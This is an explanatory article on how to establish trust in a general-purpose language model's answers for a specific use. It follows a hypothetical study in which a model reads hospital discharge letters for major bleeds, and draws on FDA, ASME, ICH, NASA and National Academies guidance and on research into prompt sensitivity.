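# Establishing the credibility of a general-purpose AI model's answers for a specific use

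## What does it mean for a model's answer to be credible for a particular use?

Engineers, doctors and regulators use computer models to estimate things they cannot measure directly or in time. An engineer might calculate the stress on a hip implant instead of waiting years to see how it wears, and a doctor might use a statistical model to estimate which patients will react badly to a new drug. Anyone who acts on such an estimate wants grounds for believing it. In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines *credibility* as trust, based on collected evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use.

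Nobody can test whether a model's answer is credible until someone specifies what it will be used for. *Broken Clocks and Generative Models*, by the software company Galois, gives the example of a stopped clock, which is a poor timekeeper, a good paperweight, and useless for holding a note to a refrigerator door.

### From simulation to medicine

These ideas and their vocabulary come from engineering simulation, where people could write down the equations inside their models. People who build simulations were writing about how to validate them in the 1960s, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) later turned the practice into standards for calculations of solid structures and fluid flow. In 2018 it published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, which matches the amount of evidence to what is at stake in the use. The FDA drew heavily on V&V 40 in its November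 2023 guidance to device makers. That guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms but not standalone machine learning, according to the agency's page on its *Credibility of Computational Models Program*. In January 2025, the FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug regulation used the main concepts of V&V 40 for the opening steps of a seven-step procedure.

### A model that reads discharge letters

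Suppose a team studying the safety of a blood thinner wants to know how many patients on it have a major bleed. Under a standard definition from the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis, a bleed is major if it kills the patient, occurs in a critical site such as the skull or spine, lowers haemoglobin by at least 2 grams per decilitre, or leads to a transfusion of at least two units of blood. Much of the evidence is in discharge letters, the summaries that hospital doctors write when a patient leaves.

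Reading the letters by hand takes too long. In *Comparison of Rule-Based Natural Language Processing and Diagnosis Code Approaches*, Draper, Anderson and colleagues (2026) judged manual review impractical for the 111,338 Mayo Clinic patients on blood thinners they had to follow. A quicker alternative is to use the diagnosis codes that hospitals record largely for billing, but their quality is uneven. In the Mayo test data, codes picked up 97% of bleeds in the brain and spine but 43% of those at other critical sites, on a small sample. In *Natural Language Processing and ICD-10 Coding for Detecting Bleeding Events*, Gaspar, Zayene and colleagues (2025) found that codes picked up only 3% of severe bleeds at Lausanne University Hospital.

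So the team gives the letters to a large language model and asks, for each one, whether the patient had a major bleed. Wang, Huang and colleagues did something similar when they tested GPT-4 on gastrointestinal bleeding in 200 discharge summaries. About 10% of the team's letters record a major bleed. The team can tolerate missing at most 5% of the bleeds, and false alarms on at most 10% of the other letters. In a batch of 1,000 letters, about 100 record a bleed, so the model may miss at most 5 of those and wrongly flag at most 90 of the other 900.

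### The working terms

The *question of interest* is the question or decision that the model's answer should help settle. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) tells device makers that this question should be about the real world, not the model, and that "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The team's question is how often patients on this drug have a major bleed. "How accurate is the language model?" would not qualify because it is about the model.

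The *context of use* is the model's exact role in answering that question, including its inputs, who uses its outputs, and what other evidence people consider alongside them. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug under trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and the question of interest is which participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose. The context of use is that a model sorts participants by risk using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and no other evidence informs the decision. In the letter study, the model receives the text of one letter and answers yes or no, and the team counts the answers. A full description of that context would also include whether anyone compares the answers with blood tests or diagnosis codes, and the fact that the model cannot detect a bleed the doctor left out of the letter.

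*Verification* means checking that a system, or an answer, meets its specification. For a simulation, Pathmanathan asks whether the programmers implemented the mathematics correctly and how large the numerical error is. For the letters, the mundane part of verification includes checking that the software passes on the whole letter without cutting off the last page, and that each answer lands in the right patient's row.

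*Validation* compares the answers with reality, or with the best available reference, for the intended use. Here that would mean comparing the model's verdicts on a sample of letters with those of clinicians who read the same letters. The clinicians' verdict is the *reference answer*, and it can be unreliable. When Draper and colleagues had staff review a random sample of patient records for bleeding, agreement between reviewers was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

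*Uncertainty quantification* estimates how wrong an answer may be and what could cause the error. A letter may be ambiguous, or the test sample may be small. The model may also answer differently on a second run, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Galois warns that the same question in the same context can get a perfect answer once and a wildly wrong one the next time.

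That leaves *applicability*, the match between the test conditions and the conditions of actual use. The match is often unavoidably poor. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* points to ethical, technological and financial obstacles to testing a biomedical model in conditions close to its real setting. The Mayo study shows how scores can fall when the conditions differ. The Mayo researchers developed and first tested their detection methods (older techniques, not language models) on a collection rich in bleeds, where more than a third of the patient-months contained one. Most scores lay between 0.545 and 0.959 on the F1 scale, which combines how many bleeds a method finds with how many of its reports are right. On a random sample of patients, with a bleed in roughly one patient-month in 900, the scores ran from 0.509 to 0.679. Rarity alone would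 account for some of the fall, since a few false alarms among thousands of uneventful months can outnumber the real bleeds.

### Why a high average is not enough

Accuracy barely distinguishes a useless program from an acceptable one here. A program that answered "no bleed" to every letter would be right 90% of the time. A model that made the most errors the team would tolerate, 5 missed bleeds and 90 false alarms, would be right 90.5% of the time.

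Accuracy can even be higher for a model the team can't use than for one it can. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that extracted events from clinical notes with a precision of 0.96 (96% of the events it reported were real) and a recall of 0.71 (it found 71% of the real events). A model with the same precision and recall on the team's 1,000 letters would be right on about 97% of them, well above the model at the edge of tolerance, but it would miss 29 bleeds when the team can accept only 5. The team could not use it to count bleeds, though it would suit a doctor who wanted genuine cases to study.

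Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues (2025) go further in *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors*, defining credibility as the *lowest* accuracy a predictor shows over every possible state of the system it describes. They acknowledge that nobody can compute this. Doing so would require the true value for every state, and anyone who had those values wouldn't need the predictor. The definition is still useful as an ideal, because a model with good average accuracy can fail on every letter from a ward that uses its own abbreviations.

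The same system can be much more accurate for one use than for another. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, had language models fill in a cardiology registry from the records of 25 heart patients, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler ones. They scored the answers against the consensus of two certified human abstractors. Overall accuracy was 89.6%. It averaged 96% on whether a patient had received a certain medicine or suffered a certain event, but 62% on when things happened, and the time of arrival at the hospital was right for 5 of the 25 patients. A registry that counts who received which drug might well accept this set-up, but a hospital could not rely on it to measure how long patients wait between arrival and treatment.

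Neither of them could have seen the problem in the headline figure. Easy questions that apply to nearly every patient raised it, and it drops to 84.0% when each question counts equally. The models' responses also gave little warning, since they declined only 1% of the time despite instructions to decline when unsure. The timing category has only four questions, with accuracy ranging from 20% to 88%, and Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, also supplied the human abstractors who set the standard. Still, 5 correct arrival times out of 25 is too low to attribute to chance.

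### Feeling sure, and having an explanation

Credibility in this sense depends on evidence, but a user's confidence can rise or fall without any. Researchers who study automation aim for *calibrated trust*, in which people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants and no more. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews literature that gives reasons to doubt that people will do this. In experiments, explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. People also rely more on an AI when checking it takes more work, as it does for a team with a hundred thousand letters.

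Explanations might still be useful as evidence about the model, regardless of how they affect the reader. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that being able to interpret a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, and that trust should depend on evidence about how the model behaves, which comes mostly from running it on new cases. The argument is conceptual and doesn't report an experiment. Under this argument, looking inside the model could add to the evidence from tests, but an explanation could not replace that evidence.

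### Models without a fixed purpose

All of these terms assume that somebody knows what the model is for. Gaspar and colleagues trained their own bleeding detector on 280 letters that clinicians had labelled for that one job, so its purpose was easy to state. A *general-purpose model* has no single intended task. Its developers first train it on a very broad body of data, which for a large language model means learning to predict the next piece of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. The user supplies the task in a *prompt*, the written instruction that goes in with the letter. The same model may be used to sort bleeds and to draft rental contracts. Its developers probably never wrote down what it should do with a discharge letter, so the team has to write that specification itself, and any evidence it gathers will apply to the model as used with that prompt and the software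 around it.

Such a model is also opaque. It stores what it has learned in billions of numerical *weights*, and nobody can point to the one that makes it interpret "coffee-ground vomit" as a sign of bleeding, whereas an engineer who simulates a hip implant can point to the equation behind a result. Aldieri and colleagues describe this as a difference in the kind of causal knowledge a model contains. The equation is explicit and has survived many attempts to refute it, while a trained predictor has only the causal knowledge implicit in its data, mixed with correlations that may not hold elsewhere. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the same weights produce that text, so it also needs evidence to support it.

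Opacity can also be commercial. According to the US National Academies, proprietary weights, restricted data and closed infrastructure often prevent rigorous verification and validation. Their advice to the Department of Energy, *DOE Should Develop AI-Based Foundation Models Fused With Traditional Computational Methods*, finds that both still need much work for models of this kind.

### The producer or the product

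A team can come to rely on an answer from such a source in two ways. One is to establish trust in the model that produced it. The team tests the model on letters for which it has reference answers, and infers from the results how far to believe the model on letters that nobody has read. Validation in engineering works this way, and it depends on whether the inference from tested letters to untested ones is sound.

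The other is to check the product without evaluating its producer. The clearest example comes from mathematics. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains de Bruijn's criterion, under which a large, unreliable program may search for a proof as long as a small, trusted program checks the result. Similarly, people can check a finished Sudoku that they could not have solved. If the checker is sound, the opacity of the search program doesn't matter.

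However, a check is evidence only about the thing it was run on. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. The verdict can be correct about the artefact even when the artefact does not match the claim. Suppose the team tells the model to back each "yes" with a sentence from the letter, and a short program confirms that the sentence is there. If the sentence reads "gastrointestinal haemorrhage in 2019", the program correctly confirms the quotation even though the model's "yes" is wrong for this hospital stay.

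When the model answers "no", there is no sentence in the letter to quote as evidence. At the highest error rates the team will tolerate, the model flags 185 of every 1,000 letters, and 95 of those record a bleed. A nurse who carefully reread all 185 could weed out the 90 false alarms but would find none of the 5 missed bleeds, which are among the other 815 letters. The team therefore needs either someone to read those letters too or a reason to trust the model's "no" answers.

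## How much evidence does a particular use require?

Clinicians have to read the test letters to check that the model's "no" answers are right. This costs money, and the evidence will be incomplete however many letters they read. The team therefore needs a way to decide when it has enough evidence.

Medical device makers had the same difficulty with simulations. Each company followed its own practices, and Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues write that disagreement over how much validation to require held back the acceptance of simulations, especially by regulators. The FDA and ASME worked with device companies and software suppliers to develop V&V 40, which ties the evidence required to the risk of relying on the model.

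### Influence and consequence

A team that follows V&V 40 writes down the question of interest and the context of use, then assesses model influence and decision consequence. *Model influence* is the weight that the model's answer carries in the decision, relative to other evidence. *Decision consequence* is the harm that follows if the decision is wrong. Together they determine the *model risk*. Because both depend on how the model is used, the same simulation can be low-risk in one project and high-risk in another.

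ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) is a worked example about the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone. Trays come in several sizes, and engineers use a simulation to pick the worst-case size for a physical fatigue test. Less depends on the simulation because the physical test will show whether the chosen tray cracks. But if the simulation picked the wrong tray, a weaker one goes untested, and the physical test can't reveal the mistake.

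Risk then determines how rigorous each kind of evidence must be. V&V 40 divides the evidence into 13 *credibility factors*, which include the quality of the software, the size of the numerical error, the range of test conditions and the relevance of the tests to the context of use. For each factor, the team lists possible levels of effort, from slight to thorough, and picks one that suits the risk. If the letter team did this for its reference answers, the lowest level might be one clinician reading each test letter. At the highest level, two clinicians might read each letter separately and a third settle their disagreements.

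Drug regulators take much the same approach to models used in drug development, including machine learning models. The *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) comes from an international council of regulators and drug companies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted it in January 2026, with effect from July, and the FDA has issued the same text as final guidance. Under the guideline, developers rate influence and consequence as low, medium or high and justify each rating. They should generally rate influence as high if a decision rests on the model's results alone. When the two ratings differ, the more important one may determine the overall risk, and the developer has to explain the choice.

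### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 applies these ideas to AI whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery or office work such as drafting documents. A model that reads discharge letters for a drug-safety study would probably fall within its scope, because the agency's examples include processing reports of side effects from drugs already on sale.

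The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The FDA labels it "not for implementation", and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting a final version. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), updated in October, still describes it as a non-binding draft. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency has asked for comments on a different, competency-based approach for medical devices that use generative AI.

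In steps 1 to 3, a company defines the question of interest and the context of use, and assesses the model risk. The FDA illustrates these steps with two imaginary drugs. One is the drug already mentioned, for which a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours. The FDA rates the model risk as high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. Nothing else informs the decision, and a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment.

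The other drug is an injection that comes in multidose vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to check that it contains the right volume. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, for instance if a nurse can't draw out the full labelled amount, so the consequence is high. However, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch before releasing the batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

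The low rating for influence is reasonable for some errors and doubtful for others. If the filling machine drifts and underfills a whole batch, the sample will reveal it even if the model misses it. But suppose one vial in a thousand is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20 vials. The sample has about a 2% chance of including an underfilled one, so the model is in practice the only check. These numbers are illustrative because the FDA gives no sample size or fault rate, but the right rating depends on the actual values.

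The FDA tells companies to judge decision consequence by the severity and probability of the harm, without considering how anyone uses the model. Otherwise, a manufacturer could count a safeguard such as the sample measurements twice, first to lower the model's influence and again to lower the decision consequence.

In Step 4, which takes up much of the guidance, the company writes a plan for gathering evidence. It describes the model, the data used to develop it and how its developers trained it, and explains how it will test the finished model. The test data must be independent of the development data and could, for example, come from a different health system. The company reports how it obtained its reference answers and how reliable that method is. It explains how well the test data match the conditions of use, and gives every performance estimate with a confidence interval, a range that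 allows for the limited size of the test. If a person will work alongside the model, the company should test the two together.

The FDA may ask for very little of this for some low-risk models. For high-risk ones, it may ask for everything on the list and more, and it expects stricter acceptance criteria. Some of the items are difficult for a team that pays to use a commercial developer's language model. For example, the FDA asks anyone using a pre-trained model to specify the data used to train it, which commercial developers seldom disclose in full.

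In step 5 the company carries out the plan, and in step 6 it reports the results and any departures from the plan. The agency strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before they start. For safety monitoring of drugs already on sale, however, companies may go through all the steps without consulting the agency first. They generally keep the documents themselves and produce them when the agency asks, for instance at an inspection. If the letter study falls into this category, it might be that nobody outside the team examines its plan until the results are already in use.

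Step 7 is the decision on whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If the evidence falls short, the FDA describes five possible outcomes:

- The company adds other kinds of evidence, so that less depends on the model.
- It assesses the model more rigorously, or adds development data.
- It puts controls in place to reduce the risk.
- It changes the modelling approach.
- The company or the agency rejects the context of use, or the company revises it and tries again.

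Some of these would help the letter team more than others. Diagnosis codes are an obvious source of additional evidence, but if they were as poor as those at Lausanne, the team would still rely almost entirely on the model. Revising the context of use might work better, for instance by using the model only to find cases for a doctor to study.

The FDA's two examples stop after step 3 because the right evidence depends on details that a hypothetical case can't capture, so the guidance contains no worked example of how much evidence a medium-risk model needs.

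### Three ways to read the letters

Suppose regulators will use the bleeding rate to decide whether the blood thinner needs a stronger warning. If the study counts too few bleeds, doctors may keep giving the drug to patients who would be safer on another one. If it counts too many, patients may lose a drug that protects them from strokes. The decision consequence is therefore high, however the team arranges the reading. It would be lower if the rate were used only to decide whether to pay for a fuller study.

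**If the model is the only reader,** its influence is high, and so is the model risk. The team's tolerances are also too loose for this arrangement. With a model that only just met them, the team would report 185 bleeds in 1,000 letters when the true number is 100.

The team can correct the count if it knows the model's error rates. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of letters flagged, and divides the result by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

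(0.185 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.10

That gives the true 10%. But the correction is accurate only if the rates used in it hold for the study. Suppose the model raised false alarms on 10% of the test letters without a bleed, but on only 8% of such letters in the study. It will flag 167 letters, and a team that still assumes 10% will estimate about 79 bleeds instead of 100, a worse estimate even though the model has improved.

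The team could instead use the raw count and set a tighter limit. It can't rely on missed bleeds to cancel out false alarms, so to keep the count from exceeding the true number by more than 10%, it could allow at most 10 false alarms among the 900 letters without a bleed, or about 1.1%.

If nurses accurately reread the flagged letters, only the 95 real bleeds remain in the count. The 10% limit on false alarms then affects the nurses' workload but hardly affects the result. The model has little influence over the flagged letters, because a nurse makes the final decision on each. It has as much influence as before over the other letters, which nobody rereads.

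The team needs only modest evidence about false alarms but strong evidence about missed bleeds, because the nurses would see no sign in their work if the model missed 20 bleeds instead of 5. A single rating of "medium" for this arrangement would hide that difference. The team could also reread a random sample of the unflagged letters, much as the vial manufacturer measures a sample from each batch. A large enough sample would show whether the model was missing many bleeds, though the team would not find every missed bleed this way.

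**A person also reads every letter.** If the team investigates each disagreement, a bleed goes uncounted only when both readers miss it. The model's influence is now low but the consequence is still high, so by analogy with the vials, the model risk is medium.

If the person and the model each missed 5% of the bleeds and their errors were unrelated, they would both miss about 1 bleed in 400. But their errors are probably related, because a vague letter is hard for any reader. The person must read each letter before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise, a tired person may simply agree with the model, and the second reading will add much less than it appears to.

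This arrangement loses the labour savings that made the model attractive, and it would be impractical for a hundred thousand letters. It makes more sense for a small study, or for the first few hundred letters of a large one, where the human readings would also test the model.

### Scales and tiers

Other organisations assess the evidence on a scale. While NASA was developing NASA-STD-7009, its standard for models and simulations, *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, proposed scoring the rigour of the work behind a simulation. The paper separated the level of rigour a use requires from the level the modellers achieved, so a decision maker can see where the work falls short. The current version of the standard has a scale from 0 to 4.

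Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for US nuclear weapons, developed the *predictive capability maturity model*. Assessors score a simulation from 0 to 3 on six aspects, including its physics, numerical accuracy and validation. Level 0 suits early studies in which little depends on the simulation, and level 3 suits high-consequence decisions that depend on it. Sandia thus built influence and consequence into the levels, whereas V&V 40 has the team assess them separately.

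The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), which advises the Department of Energy on large general-purpose models, has three tiers of acceptance criteria. The kind of evidence changes from one tier to the next, as well as the amount:

| Use | What developers should provide |
|---|---|
| Exploratory science | Reproducible results that are consistent with known physics |
| Regulatory use | A full record of the data and training, and uncertainty estimates with validated coverage |
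| Real-time control | Guaranteed response times on the real control hardware, tests of how the model behaves when operators intervene, and a documented way to fail safely |

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the range a method gives contains the true value. The letter study belongs in the regulatory tier if an agency will act on it, and in the exploratory tier if it only helps the team decide what to study next.

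A model that fails validation for one tier may still be useful in a lower one. The National Academies suggest restricting such a model to advisory or exploratory work, or running it in *shadow mode*, where people record its answers but do not act on them. For now, they consider general-purpose models suitable for exploration and advice, but would not use them for control, protection or licensing until there are suitable methods of assurance.

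### Is there a pass mark?

None of these procedures sets a limit on how many missed bleeds the letter team should accept. In *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, the engineer Barna Szabó considers this a basic flaw in the ASME and NASA standards. He argues that the standards establish credibility, which depends on whether people carried out the right activities, but not reliability, which depends on how accurate the predictions are. A model can comply fully with the standards and still have no error figure for the decision at hand.

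Szabó describes a commander who must decide whether to destroy a damaged helicopter or have it flown 250 miles for repair. The commander needs the probability that it will fail catastrophically on the way, and a chart of scores from 0 to 4 does not provide one. The example is a good one, although Szabó's company works in simulation software and would gain if customers demanded such figures. The criticism also applies to the FDA's draft, which makes acceptance criteria "more stringent" as risk rises but never gives them numerical values.

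No single threshold could suit every use. In the letter study, the acceptable false-alarm rate was 10% when nurses checked the model's answers and about 1% for an uncorrected count without them. A universal requirement of 95% accuracy would have passed the model that was right on 97% of the letters but missed 29 bleeds. The people who know the decision have to work out the threshold from what that decision requires.

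Regulators can require developers to set their criteria before they see the results. Under the EMA guideline, developers define technical criteria in advance for their particular question and explain how these match the model risk. The National Academies likewise want quantitative criteria for a specific task before testing begins. A team that has committed to missing at most 5% of bleeds can't decide afterwards that 8% was acceptable. The FDA also asks for confidence intervals, and NASA requires modellers to give decision makers an estimate of the uncertainty in their results.

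This answers only part of the objection. A company that sets its own limits has an incentive to choose lenient ones, and in safety monitoring it may set them without consulting the regulator first. "High", "medium" and "low" do not convert into numbers, so two careful teams could agree that a use is high-risk and still set different limits. The procedure requires each team to state and defend its limit so that a regulator can challenge it, but it does not guarantee that the limit will be a good one.

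A team that has a sensible limit must still find out whether its model meets it. Engineers can estimate part of the error in a simulation without test cases. Szabó describes how they solve the same equations repeatedly, dividing the structure into smaller and smaller pieces, until the calculated stress settles towards a fixed value. The distance from that value is an estimate of the numerical error. Engineers also need experiments to find out whether the equations themselves are right.

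A language model has no equivalent. By running the model a hundred times on one letter, the team can learn how much the answers vary, but all hundred may be wrong. The National Academies conclude more generally that such models have no methods analogous to those for traditional simulations, and that the traditional methods don't carry over directly. To estimate how many bleeds its model will miss, the team has to start with letters that clinicians have already read.

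## Why can a limited set of tests justify trust in untested answers, and does this hold for language models?

If clinicians check a model's answers on 1,000 letters and then use it on 100,000 more, they have to generalise from the first set to the second. Engineers do the same when they test a hip implant under a few loads and then trust the simulation for the loads in between. Viceconti, Juarez and Curreli (2020), in *Credibility of in silico trial technologies*, observed that each research community has its own way of assessing models, which usually works for one type of model under conditions that normally hold in that field. Whether the engineers' methods suit a language model depends on what those conditions are. Aldieri and colleagues set them out for medical models in a series of statements that 35 experts supported.

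### From a few tests to every prediction

Their argument starts with a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the strain in a patient's thigh bone during a fall. A model can predict the strain from quantities that are easier to obtain, such as the bone's shape and density on a scan, only if a causal relationship connects them. Modellers either know that relationship explicitly, as a law of mechanics, or use a training procedure to extract it from data. Data show only correlations, so developers who rely on training can become confident that they have found a causal relationship only by trying to prove it wrong on new cases.

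The relationship usually holds over a limited range of each input. Equations that treat bone as perfectly elastic, for example, become less accurate as the strain increases. Aldieri and colleagues call these ranges the *limits of validity*. Within them, the error should never exceed what the use can tolerate. Since their ideal of credibility, the lowest accuracy over all states, is out of reach, they replace it with an estimate, which takes seven steps:

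1. Define the context of use and the largest error it can tolerate.
2. Find a source of true values. This must be a measurement at least ten times as accurate as the largest tolerable error.
3. Measure the prediction error in controlled experiments across the range of inputs. Every error must be below the limit.
4. Identify the possible sources of the error.
5. Estimate how much each source contributes.
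6. Check whether each contribution is distributed as expected.
7. Consider whether routine use could introduce biases that the experiments did not, or take the predictor outside its limits of validity.

Separating a simulation's error by source makes a small number of tests more informative. Part of the error is numerical, part comes from uncertain measurements of the inputs, and the rest from idealisations in the equations. Engineers know roughly how each part should behave. Random measurement error, for instance, should make predictions too high about as often as too low, so it should average out to nearly zero. If the errors behave as expected, the tests support the engineers' understanding of the model as well as its accuracy at the tested points. They then accept the remaining risk of generalising from a small sample.

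Extending the test results to untested input values still requires two assumptions. One is that the model's inputs are *necessary and sufficient*, so that nothing left out could significantly affect the result. The laws behind the model should ensure this. The model's prediction errors should then be similar for two patients with the same input values, even if they are in different hospitals.

The other assumption is that the error varies smoothly. If the error is small for falls at angles of 10 and 12 degrees, it should also be small at 11. Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, write that differential equations ensure that a model's output is smooth and not chaotic. This claim is too broad, since the equations used to forecast weather are sensitive to small changes, but it is reasonable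 for a bone under load.

### What a trained predictor lacks

A predictor trained on data gives its developers no reason to believe that its inputs are complete. Aldieri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "silent" variable, one that affects the result but hardly varied in the training data. For example, a model might predict the level of a drug in the blood from age and weight, after training only on patients with healthy kidneys. Kidney function affects the drug level, but the developers could not have learned this from the training data. If the test patients also have healthy kidneys, the errors will be small. On a kidney ward, the predictions could be badly wrong even though every patient's age and weight lie well within the tested range.

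The consensus statement describes the inputs of such a model as sufficient but perhaps not necessary. This wording is confusing, because in ordinary logic a missing cause makes the inputs insufficient. The practical point is that good results at one hospital do not imply good results at another, even for patients with the same inputs.

Viceconti and colleagues conclude that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification can all be extended to trained predictors, but that a predictor is credible only for the conditions in which it was validated. If the hospital or the ethnic mix of the patients changes, nothing ensures that the errors will stay the same. They advise developers to start with a narrow context of use and widen it as they collect new test sets. Aldieri and colleagues recommend the same, and suggest adding a check that refuses unfamiliar cases.

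Smoothness is easier to deal with because developers can test for it. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a trained model that replaces a slower simulation of hip fractures. At many points across the input range, they change one input at a time by 1% and measure how much the predicted strain changes. Both the average and the largest change should be small.

The same example shows how hard it is to establish a worst case. The largest prediction error in the test set was 1,282 microstrain (millionths of the bone's length), against a limit of 1,300. More tests could raise that maximum but not lower it, so passing by 18 microstrain is weak evidence that no error exceeds the limit.

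Viceconti and colleagues also concede that physics-based models of the body seldom live up to the theory. Many leave out a large part of human physiology on the assumption, which may be wrong, that it doesn't matter. The difference between the two kinds of model is therefore partly one of degree. An engineer has a reason, though possibly a bad one, to think the list of inputs is complete, while the developer of a trained predictor has only the data.

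### Letters instead of measurements

Both papers are mainly about predictors that turn a list of numbers into a single number. Viceconti and colleagues explicitly exclude models that sort cases into categories, while Aldieri and colleagues expect categories to cause operational but not conceptual difficulties. Nearly every step of the argument is hard to apply to a language model that answers "yes" or "no" about a letter.

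A predicted strain may be off by a tolerable amount, but a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong. The consensus procedure requires every tested error to be below the limit, so the model would fail it the first time it answered "no" for a patient who had a major bleed. The team's own standard, at most 5 missed bleeds in 100, is what Aldieri and colleagues would call a standard of *reliability*, which concerns the probability of an unacceptable error. They reserve *credibility* for assurance that no error within the limits of validity will be unacceptable, and argue that medical regulation requires that assurance. Probably no reader of discharge letters, including a doctor, could provide it.

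The team can't measure the true value either. No instrument detects bleeds in letters ten times more accurately than the study needs, so the team has to rely on clinicians. The reviewers at the Mayo Clinic agreed with each other only moderately well. The team also can't check whether the errors scatter around zero. It can sort the wrong answers by apparent cause, such as an ambiguous letter or an overlooked transfusion, but no theory predicts how many of each to expect.

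Nobody can list the features of the text that affect the model's answer, even though the model receives only the prompt and the letter. Layout might be a silent variable. Suppose all the test letters come from a hospital whose template puts past illnesses under their own heading, and the model relies on that heading to tell old bleeds from new ones. At a hospital where doctors write one continuous paragraph, the model might count a bleed from 2019 as new.

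The limits of validity are just as hard to state. For a predictor with numerical inputs, Viceconti and colleagues set them at the smallest and largest observed values of each input. No letter is the smallest or largest in any useful sense. The team could record each letter's length, but a letter of ordinary length may still be full of abbreviations that appeared in none of the test letters.

Smoothness needs a new definition, since a small change to a text can reverse its meaning. If a doctor deletes "no" from "no evidence of bleeding", the right answer changes, and so should the model's. Measuring how similar two texts are does not solve this. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) points out that common similarity measures can give a high score to two sentences when one says the patient has chest pain and the other says the patient denies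 it.

The closest equivalent of smoothness is probably that texts with the same meaning should get the same answer. The mathematics does not guarantee this. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a language model as a mathematical function and explains why rewording a prompt can shift the output. It uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its rate of change. Even a smooth function can be steep, and a small shift can turn a marginal "yes" into a "no". How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

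### Does rewording change the answers?

Wording can vary in the prompt, which the team writes and could have phrased in many ways, and in the letters, which many doctors write, each in their own style.

In the experiment closest to the letter study, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) wrote three prompts to extract the same information from hospital discharge summaries. One was in continuous prose, another told the model to quote the relevant passages first, and the third was a questionnaire. Murin ran all three on the same 1,500 summaries through two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with random word choice turned off. When the larger model had to pick the main reason for admission from 47 categories, changing the prompt changed its choice on about one summary in eight. Switching between the larger and smaller models changed the choice on nearly half of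 the summaries.

The prompts also covered 17 specific facts, such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury, and the model could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". With the larger model, agreement between prompts was typically 0.68 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement was about whether a summary ruled something out or just didn't mention it. After Murin merged "no" with "not documented", agreement rose to 0.91.

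This is encouraging for the letter team, which needs to know only whether a letter records a major bleed. However, complications acquired in hospital were among the four facts with the lowest agreement, and some major bleeds would be complications of this kind. Murin had also used an automated procedure to revise the questionnaire where it clashed with the other two prompts, so prompts written by three different engineers might agree less. Because no clinician labelled the summaries, the figures measure only how stable the answers were.

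Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier research came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid scoring method that missed many correct answers. When another language model instead judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer, Gemma's accuracy hardly varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

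Individual answers varied more across prompts than the averages did. When people checked the responses to 300 questions, only 73% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. This might not matter for a count of bleeds, since an error on one letter under one prompt can offset an error on a different letter under another, but it would matter to a doctor who asks about one patient.

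Models seem to grade more consistently when the criterion is concrete. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade texts using five equivalent versions of each grading instruction. Agreement between repeated runs with an unchanged instruction was 0.89. With reworded instructions it fell to 0.40 by one of the paper's averages and 0.24 by another, both far below the 0.80 for people given the same rewordings. But when the models judged whether a given passage supported an answer, which is probably the task most like looking for a bleed in a letter, their agreement averaged 0.69. Random word choice can reduce agreement as much as rewording does. When Subasic and colleagues raised it to a moderate level, agreement between runs of the same instruction fell to 0.39.

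The range of possible answers matters too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that most leading models handled reworded instructions well when they had only a few possible actions, but that several did much worse on open-ended research tasks. A misreading at the start of such a task can send the model down an entirely different path. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which models had no set goal and were free to choose what to do. In one scenario, a Qwen model stated in 60% of runs with the original prompt that it needed an instruction. This rate fell to 0% with one rewording and rose to 100% with another, although each version was run only ten times.

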